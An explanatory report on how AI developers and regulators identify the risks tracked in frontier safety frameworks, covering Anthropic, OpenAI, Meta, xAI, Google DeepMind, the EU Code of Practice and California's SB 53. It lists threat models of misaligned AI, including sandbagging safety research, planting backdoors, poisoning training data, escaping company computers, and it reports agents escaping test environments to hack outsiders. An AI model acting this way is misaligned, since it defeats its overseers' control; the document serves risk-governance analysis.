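# How AI developers identify the risks their frontier safety frameworks track

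## What risk identification is and what it has to find

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which severe risks it watches for in its most capable models, how it tests for them, and what it will do if the results are bad. Developers began publishing these frameworks in 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and during 2025 twelve companies published or updated theirs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped guide, calls the frameworks the most detailed kind of voluntary risk management that AI companies have.

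The core of a framework is usually a set of if-then commitments. For example, if testing shows that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer has to tighten security around the model, add safeguards to the public version and monitor its use. Several developers acted on these commitments in 2025, applying the stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed such a threshold.

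Developers set thresholds, design tests and prepare responses only for risks they have identified. Some safeguards are general enough that they can also help with problems nobody planned for. For example, releasing a model to a small group first gives the developer a chance to react. Still, a lot depends on how developers draw up their list of risks.

The developers' lists of risks look fairly similar. Bengio and colleagues tabulated the frameworks of twelve developers as of late 2025, though companies revise these documents often, so the details date quickly. Eleven of the twelve name biological or chemical weapons, usually as part of the wider category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Eleven mention cyberattack or malware. Nine cover AI that acts or improves itself without people in charge, but in varying terms. For example, xAI and the Korean company Naver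 write of loss of control, while Amazon and the coding company Magic list automated AI research. Only three frameworks, those of Google, NVIDIA and the Emirati company G42, include manipulation of people.

NVIDIA's list stands out for including unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's for including child sexual exploitation. The frameworks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and fake intimate images made without consent, although Bengio and colleagues count both as prominent risks. The lists could broadly agree because the developers each worked out the right answer or because they read each other's documents, and the lists alone aren't enough to tell which.

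### The step before any measuring

Risk managers in other industries have a standard order of work, and people who write about AI risk mostly borrow it. The usual reference is ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known by its number, ISO 31000. It comes from the International Organization for Standardization and applies to any kind of organisation. ISO confirmed it in 2023 and has since marked it for revision. It is guidance only, so nobody can earn a certificate for following it. An organisation first decides on the scope of the exercise and the criteria it will use, and then takes four steps:

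1. Identify: find, recognise and describe the risks.
2. Analyse: work out how likely each one is and how bad it would be.
3. Evaluate: compare the result with the criteria and decide whether the risk is acceptable.
4. Treat: do something about the risks that aren't.

After that it monitors the results and goes round again.

Much of what the public sees of AI safety testing, such as benchmark scores and tests for dangerous capabilities, belongs mainly to the second step. For example, a test of whether a model can help with virology measures how much help it gives. The risk was identified earlier, when somebody decided that virology was worth asking about. The boundary is blurry, however, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that many techniques belong to more than one step.

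ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which is broad enough to include good outcomes. Safety engineers define it more narrowly as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is much closer to what AI developers mean in their frameworks.

Suppose a developer trains a model that is very good at finding exploitable flaws in software. That ability is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, although it does no harm by itself and is also useful to people who defend networks. An event is something that happens, such as a criminal gang using the model to break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records. A consequence is a result of the event, such as cancelled operations or patients dying while they wait for treatment. A threat model describes the whole route to harm, including who acts, what steps they take and what results. A control is any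 measure that changes the risk, such as checking the identity of users who ask for help with security work.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a "threat model" in AI research is close to a "hazardous event" in safety engineering, so the two fields sometimes discuss the same thing under different names.

A hazard can be an ability, a tendency, such as making up facts, or something about how the model is deployed. The flaw-finding model poses different risks once a company connects it to a live network and leaves it running overnight. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks focus on what models can do and, to some extent, what they tend to do, but are less systematic about the tools a model can use and the setting it works in. If that's right, the lists could have gaps even within familiar categories. For example, a developer may track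 cyberattacks but miss one made possible by an ordinary customer's settings.

The output of identification is usually a risk register, which records each risk with its priority, the person responsible for it and the plan for dealing with it. Safety engineers keep a similar record called a hazard log. Ziosi and colleagues want the register to also record the assumptions behind the search, the methods used and every change over time. Without this information, outsiders have a hard time interpreting a gap in the register.

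### Never thought of, or thought of and dropped

A risk category may be missing from a framework because nobody at the company thought of it, or because somebody did and the company decided to leave it out. Deciding whether to keep or drop a risk that people have already identified is called screening. A better search for risks can fix a failure of identification, but it can't fix faulty screening, because the company would still drop risks it should keep.

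Three of the twelve frameworks included manipulation in late 2025. The other nine developers could read about it in Google's framework, so they can hardly have left it out because nobody had described it. The same goes for fake intimate images, whose harms are well documented. A developer might leave out these risks because it thinks the harm falls below the level a framework is for, or because it handles the problem elsewhere, such as in its acceptable use rules. Some risks are neither fully included nor left out. Anthropic's policy at the time, for example, listed cyber operations as a risk still under assessment. Public documents are unlikely to show screening in progress much more clearly than this.

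Screening can also happen so early that it hardly looks like a decision. An influential proposal by Clymer and colleagues for AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, covers only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues question how this limit applies to ordinary hazards like goal misspecification, where developers train a system towards a subtly wrong objective. They ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only once the damage reaches billions, and who decides. They also mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which could amplify bias or cause psychological harm without producing a catastrophe of that size.

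Some minimum severity seems reasonable, since a company can't track every hazard. But if the company applies that minimum at the start, it has to judge how bad a hazard could get before the second step, analysis, where that question belongs. It can then drop a hazard that looks minor when first described before anyone traces what it could lead to.

When a risk is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer overlooked it or deliberately left it out. A register that listed the dropped risks, with reasons, would show which omissions were deliberate. Bengio and colleagues report that policymakers have limited visibility into how developers identify risks in practice, so for many missing categories an outsider can only guess whether the omission was intended.

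### Three ways to be surprised

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, sorts these failures more finely. Aven uses "black swan" to mean an extreme event that is surprising relative to somebody's knowledge and beliefs, so an event that surprises one person may not surprise another. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, distinguishes three types, and the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), to which Aven was a key contributor, gives everyday examples of them.

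Some events are unknown to everyone. The standard example is a new type of virus, which no scientist could have listed before it appeared. The AI equivalent is a hazard that nobody has yet described.

Other events are known to someone, but not to the people doing the assessment. For example, John drinks every day from a container that normally holds water, and one day it holds poison. Many people know this can happen, but John hadn't considered it. He would have found the poison if he had checked the container more carefully. An AI developer is in the same position when a hazard is described in an academic paper that none of its staff have read.

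Sometimes assessors know about an event but exclude it because they consider its probability negligible. Analysts did this with a tsunami like the one that struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. This is a failure of screening, whereas the virus and John's poison are failures of identification.

Real cases don't always fit a single category. Until around 1960, the accepted view was that natural gas cannot explode in the open air. Experiments supported this view, but they used too little gas, and later trials with larger volumes showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open. The hazard was arguably both unknown to everyone and considered but dismissed. AI evaluators can make the same kind of mistake. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluators may test a model with less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will give it, and so miss what it can do.

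A complete list of single hazards can still miss an accident in which several things go wrong together, as happened in the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Any drilling company would list a blowout, the uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from a well. But according to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, nobody had foreseen the combination of failures that occurred in this one. The crew misjudged pressure tests and missed fluid entering the well even though the log data showed it. The system for diverting gas was overwhelmed, and the valve that should have sealed the well failed.

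Aven treats the three types separately because they call for different measures. Hazards known to someone else are the easiest to deal with, at least in principle, because assessors can find them by reading more widely and asking more people. For a hazard the assessors have already dismissed, more reading may not help, since they know about it. Someone has to review the judgement and the reasons for it, preferably a person who didn't make it.

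The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association writes a probability as P(A|K), the probability of event A given background knowledge K. Most people would assign a probability of 0.5 to heads for both an ordinary coin and a strange coin they aren't allowed to inspect, even though K is strong for the ordinary coin and almost empty for the strange one. Similarly, a "negligible" risk rating can be based on decades of operating data or on a hunch, and readers can't tell which from the word alone.

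A risk that is negligible in a single case can also become significant at scale. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association notes that an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at one offshore installation has a probability of about 1 in 100 across a hundred of them. The multiplier is much larger for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that 700 million people were already using leading AI systems every week. If one in ten million of them attempted a particular misuse in a given week, there would be about seventy attempts that week.

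Hazards unknown to everyone are the hardest to identify, because developers can't ask someone better informed or revisit an earlier judgement. Open-ended searching may find some of them, but there are statistical limits to what any search can establish about what it missed. For the hazards that remain, safety engineers rely on resilience, the ability of an organisation or system to absorb shocks that nobody predicted. Resilience is useful preparation for when identification fails, but it doesn't identify any further hazards.

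The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association considers events of this last type not very likely in the petroleum industry, which has strong knowledge and long experience. Developers of general-purpose AI can't assume the same about their models. A chemical plant has a fixed purpose, so engineers can check its design by asking what happens if a pipe has no flow, too much or too little, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use to deviate from. It also has little accident history, and its developers discover many of its abilities only after training, sometimes after other people have connected it to new tools.

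## How developers describe their own threat modelling

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes an unusual amount about how it chooses the risks it tracks. The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy is built around a table of four thresholds at which Anthropic thinks developers need stronger protections:

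- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon.
- AI that can stand in for the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this sort.
- Misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings, with enough access and independence that it could plausibly commit sabotage and make a later catastrophe much more likely.
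- AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering at least these threats every three to six months. Section 3.3 of the policy also requires each report to give the criteria Anthropic used to decide which threat models to assess. The company's specialists do the assessment and draft the report. Colleagues then look for gaps and weak methods, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, give final approval and share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At least 200 employees see the full text. The public version has some passages removed, and Anthropic must disclose each removal.

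Some models require an extra analysis between reports. A model that Anthropic uses only internally requires one when the company decides that the model could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. Both risks are already in the table, so a model that was dangerous in a new way might not trigger the extra analysis.

Anthropic can add a row to the table only by changing the policy, which requires the board's approval. It keeps the old versions on a public page, with brief explanations of what changed (Anthropic, 2026). This record is useful because it includes some decisions to downgrade a risk. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It explained that it had chosen the original threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned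 more about the threats. The same revision added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

### Anthropic's criteria, and the missing row for cyberattack

Anthropic first applied the new rules in February 2026, and an appendix to that month's *Risk Report* (2026) lists its criteria for ranking threats. Anthropic gives priority to threats that are both likely and potentially very damaging, and in which AI clearly adds to what other technologies already make possible. Types of attack that have historically been rare or not very damaging rank lower, unless there is a specific reason to think AI will change the pattern. Anthropic also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether a threat would arrive with little warning.

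Anthropic's damage criterion refers to expected damage, which is the probability of each potential harm multiplied by its size, summed over all harms. The company sometimes estimates this roughly and sometimes reasons informally.

Anthropic's treatment of sabotage illustrates its method. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would do harm H, so its expected harm is pH. If a misaligned model quietly corrupted safety research and made the catastrophe 50% more likely, it would add 0.5pH of expected harm. Anthropic concludes that sabotage could be nearly as serious as the catastrophes it would lead to. But p and H come from other threats that Anthropic already prioritises, so the calculation leaves out sabotage that leads to a catastrophe nobody has listed.

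Anthropic describes how it chooses among candidate threats but not how it comes up with them. The same appendix describes the company's wider research, on subjects including child safety, self-harm, jobs, cyberattacks and sycophancy. Candidates presumably come out of that work, though Anthropic doesn't describe a step at which, say, a finding about self-harm is considered for the list. Anthropic says it keeps the list short because it thinks it will develop better safeguards by concentrating on a few risks, and that some of those safeguards will carry over to other risks.

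Cyberattack is the most surprising omission from the table, because almost every other developer tracks it. Anthropic doesn't specifically explain the omission in version 3.4. In the February appendix, it mentions cyberattacks as something its threat intelligence researchers study when they monitor how attackers use AI, and then makes its general argument for a short list. So Anthropic knew about the risk and dropped it from this list.

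It's harder to tell which criterion cyberattacks failed. They are common and AI clearly has a role in them, so they most likely failed on severity. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and past cyberattacks have fallen well short of that. This is an inference, not Anthropic's stated reason. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that cyber was still missing from the core threat models in August.

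Anthropic says that the policy isn't meant to be comprehensive and that the company deals with legal requirements in separate documents, so the omission of cyberattacks doesn't mean that Anthropic ignores them.

### The claim that "threat modeling is sufficient"

Anthropic has broken down sabotage in particular detail, beginning with a 2025 pilot report on the model Claude Opus 4. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced nine representative pathways to catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) described these as the "most salient pathways", a modest claim that leaves room for many less salient ones. An internal stress-testing team and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the work.

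By February 2026 the list had eight pathways. The missing one was about a model damaging Anthropic itself, for example by leaking its secrets. The remaining eight are:

1. Holding back effort across safety research in general.
2. Sabotaging particular pieces of safety research.
3. Planting backdoors in code to help future misaligned models.
4. Poisoning the training data of future models.
5. Escaping from the company's computers and operating independently.
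6. Running undetected inside the company.
7. Sabotaging research at other AI developers.
8. Manipulating decisions in major governments.

Anthropic also gave a page or so of the February report to "other pathways".

In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic kept the same eight but asked more of them, because it now wanted to reason about the total. It divided the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned models, before any mitigation, into three parts:

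total harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through any other pathway + harm from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose

Most of the analysis concerns the eight pathways, but the total is low only if the other two terms are also low. For harm through any other pathway, Anthropic claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient". It argues, roughly, that its staff have thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and came up with these eight possibilities. Anthropic adds that for each of the eight it has a strong case that the pathway is unlikely or that the company would catch the problem in time.

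Showing that eight known pathways are under control provides little evidence about a ninth, so the claim depends mainly on how likely the search was to find another important pathway if there was one.

Finding no ninth pathway is stronger evidence that none exists if the search was likely to find one. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 50% chance before the search that an important ninth pathway existed. If the search had a 90% chance of finding such a pathway, then finding nothing lowers the probability that one exists to about 9%. If the search had only a 20% chance of finding it, the probability is still about 44%. In general, with a starting probability q and a probability d that the search would find an existing pathway, the remaining probability is q(1 − d)/(1 − qd). Anthropic hasn't shown that its d is high. The whole pilot analysis involved hundreds of people over six months,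 which is a serious effort, but it's unclear how much of that effort went into looking for new pathways.

The list had the same eight entries in February and August. This is weak evidence that it's complete, because people who start from the previous list tend to end up with a similar one.

Anthropic could make a better argument, which doesn't need a complete list of pathways, only low expected harm from any that are missing. Some of its defences don't depend on which pathway a model follows. The most important claim in the August report is that current models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If that's true, a model following an unlisted pathway would probably leave evidence too, and monitors might notice it even though nobody had predicted that scheme. The eight listed pathways are also broad. For example, "Escaping and operating independently" covers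 many specific scenarios.

However, this argument relies less on threat modelling and more on monitoring and testing, where Anthropic reports problems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability. METR had already found, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, that the February section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic has good grounds to say that its staff looked hard and didn't find another major pathway, but "sufficient" is a stronger claim than that.

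### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI describes its threat modelling in two documents. The older, the *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk qualifies for tracking only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

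OpenAI has a second group below its tracked categories, called research categories, for risks that it doesn't yet understand well or can't yet test for. These include models copying themselves, deliberately underperforming on tests and getting around safeguards. Risks in this group may later become tracked categories. Outsiders can see that OpenAI has identified these risks but hasn't moved them up, whereas they usually can't tell this much about risks that a framework leaves out.

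In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law, while describing the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI writes in the new document that it has "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks and developing threat models (OpenAI, 2026). These draw on its own research and internal signals and, where appropriate, feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments, as well as legal and policy guidance. But the document contains little about the processes themselves. It doesn't explain, for example, whether a group meets each quarter to propose new risks, or who decides when a signal is strong enough to matter.

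OpenAI's newer document covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its severity threshold includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, which is far below Anthropic's idea of a catastrophe. Harmful manipulation isn't a tracked category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Since OpenAI wrote the newer document to meet legal requirements, some of its categories may have come from lawmakers rather than from OpenAI's own search for risks.

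OpenAI must review the document at least once a year. Safety staff, the security chief, lawyers and executives can propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process. When OpenAI makes a major change, it publishes the reasons within 30 days.

OpenAI also says that much of the knowledge relevant to nuclear risks is classified, so it can't fully study how a model might help someone build a nuclear weapon without working in a classified setting. A gap in a public threat model could therefore be due to secrecy, and doesn't necessarily mean the developer overlooked a risk. OpenAI plans to keep developing threat models with national security officials.

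In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet its "Critical" cyber threshold. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release because it couldn't rule this out. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the threshold, its first model to do so, and would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI had a threshold ready because it had put cyberattack on its list of tracked risks years earlier. A company without such a category could still respond to a model like Astra, but it would have to decide what counts as too dangerous while the model was waiting for release.

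OpenAI also had a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

### Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

Meta starts with the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. It then maps the causal pathways that could produce them, writes threat scenarios, and lists the capabilities a model would need to make each scenario possible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of these scenarios.

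Meta's Cyber 1 outcome is a fully automated break-in at a large company that follows good security practice, with up-to-date software and multi-factor login. In the scenario, the AI gets into the network, finds sensitive data, gains higher access rights, moves between machines and copies the data out, for example to demand a ransom or steal trade secrets. It does this either much more cheaply than criminals for hire or very quickly. The enabling capability is being able to solve complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional.

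Meta's scenarios are more specific than a category such as "cyberattack", and they give testers something definite to look for. Anthropic's sabotage pathways are comparably detailed, but Anthropic starts with a model that has a lot of access and considers what it might do. Meta's scenarios depend heavily on which outcomes Meta chooses at the start. Meta publishes criteria for including a risk, much like OpenAI's five, but Stelling and colleagues note that neither company explains why the categories it left out don't meet its criteria.

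xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sets out five concrete steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, and looks for the critical steps in major risk scenarios. Stelling and colleagues consider this the best published example of a risk model in any of the frameworks. It describes a risk that every major developer already knew about, though, so it's better evidence of careful analysis than of a wide search.

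Google DeepMind covered a wider range of risks than the other developers in 2025, and was the only one to include all four of cyberattack, CBRN, manipulation and automated AI research. For its thresholds, it cites published research and information that companies share through industry forums. It also uses what it calls "model independent information", including how much AI is speeding up its own research. But much of its wording is discretionary. For example, it writes that the framework "may be updated if deemed necessary", so an outsider can't predict when the company will next reconsider its list.

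### How the written commitments score

Stelling and colleagues at the risk management group SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from a proposal based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0 to 100%, where 10% means the developer barely acknowledges the subject and 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

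The median score on risk identification was 16%. OpenAI scored highest, at 32%, followed by Anthropic at 26%, Meta at 23%, and Google DeepMind and xAI at 22% each. These scores are low, but the benchmark is deliberately demanding, and AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that other industries worked out over decades.

All twelve developers scored between 0 and 10% on finding unknown risks. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, where testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA writes that it may test for "emerging risks". None of them commits to a process for discovering new categories of risk.

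Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a developer would score if it matched its best competitor on each criterion. It would score 47% for risk identification overall, about three times the median, but no more than 10% on unknown risks, because no competitor sets a good example to copy.

Stelling and colleagues quote Cohere's decision to exclude radiological and nuclear risks, and AI that acts or copies itself autonomously, because it considers studies of how likely these are to cause real harm limited and methodologically immature. If applied consistently, this rule would exclude almost any newly discovered hazard, since nobody can have studied it much yet, though some caution about weak evidence is sensible.

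The scores have serious limits, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They measure written commitments rather than what companies do. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper but gets no credit for it because the scored framework doesn't include it. The scores can also overstate what a company does. xAI committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. The scores also measure whether a process is present, not how good it is, and reasonable people could disagree about individual ratings. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall.

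A company that scores near zero on unknown risks may still look for them, but it has made no commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

At least two of the companies have changed their documents since Stelling and colleagues scored them. The version of Anthropic's policy they scored, 2.2, predates the February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic now has to publish its criteria for choosing threat models. This should raise its score for explaining exclusions, but probably won't do much for its score on finding unknown risks, because the criteria only apply to threats that someone has already proposed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also came out after the scoring. It mentions structured identification processes, which might raise OpenAI's score slightly, though describing them would raise it more.

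## What the EU Code of Practice, US law and outside proposals ask for

The four risk categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* are the four that developers must cover under the EU's code of practice, and the framework's severity threshold closely follows a California statute. Outside rules therefore determine some of the risks developers look for, though they differ a lot in how much they leave developers to decide.

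Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the market to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to such models. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show it in another way.

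### How Measure 2.1 works

The rules on identification are in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under Measure 2.1, a provider always has to include four "specified" risks:

- **CBRN:** the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
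- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to strategically distort beliefs or behaviour, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

A provider can still conclude that its model adds little to the risk of a radiological attack, for example, but it has to analyse that category of risk first.

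For everything else, the provider follows a process with three steps:

1. Compile a list of risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of each one.
3. Decide from that analysis which are systemic risks stemming from the model.

The list starts from broad types of risk to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 adds examples that providers must draw on, which go far beyond what most companies put in their frameworks. They include major accidents, public mental health, privacy, discrimination, economic security, the environment, non-human welfare, concentration of power and intimate images made without consent.

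Providers also have to take account of what they know about the model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, and of anything relevant from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Another input is model-independent information, which isn't tied to a specific model. Measure 3.1 gives eight ways to gather it:

- web searches
- literature reviews
- market analyses, for example of what competing models can do
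- reviews of training data, for example for signs of tampering
- analysis of past incidents and incident databases
- forecasts of general trends, such as growth in computing power
- expert interviews or panels
- interviews, surveys and consultations with lay people

These are examples, so a provider can choose among them. The breadth and depth of the search only have to be "appropriate" for the risk. The Code's recitals add that providers should extrapolate current trends in adoption and research. A provider therefore shouldn't ignore a risk just because few people use the model yet.

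In the second step, the provider checks each candidate risk against three essential characteristics, which come from the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, for example through products that other companies build on the model. Six further characteristics count in favour of treating the risk as systemic, such as whether the harm would happen quickly or be hard to reverse.

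The provider also looks at where each risk could come from. Appendix 1.3 gives three non-exhaustive lists of possible sources. The first has 14 capabilities, such as automating AI research, and the second has 10 propensities (tendencies), such as discriminatory bias and colluding with other models. The third has 13 affordances and other circumstances, including access to tools, the number of users and the level of human oversight. This third list is an improvement on developers' own frameworks, which Ziosi and colleagues found less systematic about tools and setting.

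Once a provider has identified a risk, Measure 2.2 requires it to write "appropriate" scenarios for how the risk might materialise. The provider chooses how many to write and how detailed to make them. Signatories can compare approaches in a forum chaired by the AI Office. One meeting dealt with scenarios for harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

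Measure 3.2 requires providers to include some open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This is the closest the Code gets to a search for unnamed hazards, but it is part of risk analysis, which comes after identification, so the testing is meant to improve understanding of a risk the provider has already identified. Surprising results can feed into the next round of identification, but no measure specifically commits a provider to open-ended testing for new categories of risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) places Measure 2.1 under the heading of classifying known risks, which seems about right.

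### A candidate fifth risk

Feakins and colleagues mention that sycophancy could cause psychological harm. If a provider is about to release a chatbot that remembers months of conversation and tends to agree with its users, the candidate risk is that it reinforces delusions or deepens isolation in a small share of a very large number of people.

The provider should put this risk on its initial list, because public mental health is one of the examples in Appendix 1.1. Harmful manipulation probably doesn't already cover it, because that category is about strategic distortion of people's beliefs and nobody in this case is acting strategically.

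The analysis is harder. If the chatbot had 100 million users and one in 10,000 were seriously harmed, that would be 10,000 people, which looks like a significant effect on public health. Several of the listed sources of risk apply, such as the number of users and the vulnerability of the social environment. Sycophancy isn't on the list of propensities, but the provider can add it.

The result then depends mostly on whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. One provider could argue that it isn't, because much weaker models also flatter their users. Another could argue that it is, because long memory, a convincing voice and skilful persuasion make the harm far worse, and all of these improve as models advance. Both arguments are defensible, and the Code has no scoring system for choosing between them, so two companies with nearly identical models could reach opposite conclusions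 in good faith.

A provider that identifies a risk as systemic has to write scenarios, run evaluations, usually bring in external evaluators, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and set criteria for what is acceptable. It can skip all of this if it decides the risk isn't systemic, so it has a financial reason to reject borderline cases.

Under Measure 7.3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, each provider sends the AI Office a Model Report that describes its identification process and the systemic risks it found. No clause specifically requires the provider to list the candidate risks it rejected and explain why. Providers do have to keep track of key decisions and show them to the Office on request, so the Office could probably get the reasoning if it knew to ask. The public gets at most a summary with sensitive material removed.

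No provider appears to have publicly reported a systemic risk beyond the four the Code names. This is only weak evidence about what providers have found, since outsiders don't see the full Model Reports. Anthropic tracks AI that speeds up AI research, which isn't one of the four by name, but the Code's description of loss of control already mentions models that autonomously create or improve other models.

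### If the AI Office thinks a provider missed a risk

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, access a model to evaluate it and require a provider to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

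If the Office disagreed with a provider's decision to dismiss the mental health risk, it could ask for the records of that decision, test the model itself and then demand mitigation. The provider couldn't end the dispute by showing that it had followed the Code, because under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The Office could also act earlier by publishing a warning about the risk, which signatories would then have to take into account under Measure 2.1.

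The Commission may already have done something like this. Its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of the risks that providers must address, and adds threats to fundamental rights to the usual four. It doesn't amend the Code, but it would make it harder for a signatory to argue that fundamental rights weren't worth considering.

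It is unclear whether the Office would notice a missing risk. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter had called for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit. They had also warned that nobody at the Office was responsible for monitoring the frontier of AI development, and recommended a foresight unit to do it.

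On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. On 6 December it was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

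Those incidents involve loss of control and cyber offence, which are both on the mandatory list. If the companies missed anything, it was more likely a scenario than a whole category, such as a safety test giving a model the chance to attack outsiders. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. But the Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers this kind of testing, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The investigations may therefore reveal little about how the Office would treat a provider that missed a category.

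### California's closed list

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve the model doing at least one of three things:

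- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The chatbot risk falls outside this definition because the harm would build up one user at a time instead of in a single incident, and because agreeing with people isn't on the list. A developer could exclude it without weighing anything up. Most political manipulation would also be excluded, however effective it was.

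Adding another kind of conduct to the definition of catastrophic risk would take new legislation, but the kinds already listed are fairly broad. The statute would apply, for example, if a model evaded its developer's control in a way nobody has described yet, as long as the damage could be large enough. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers.

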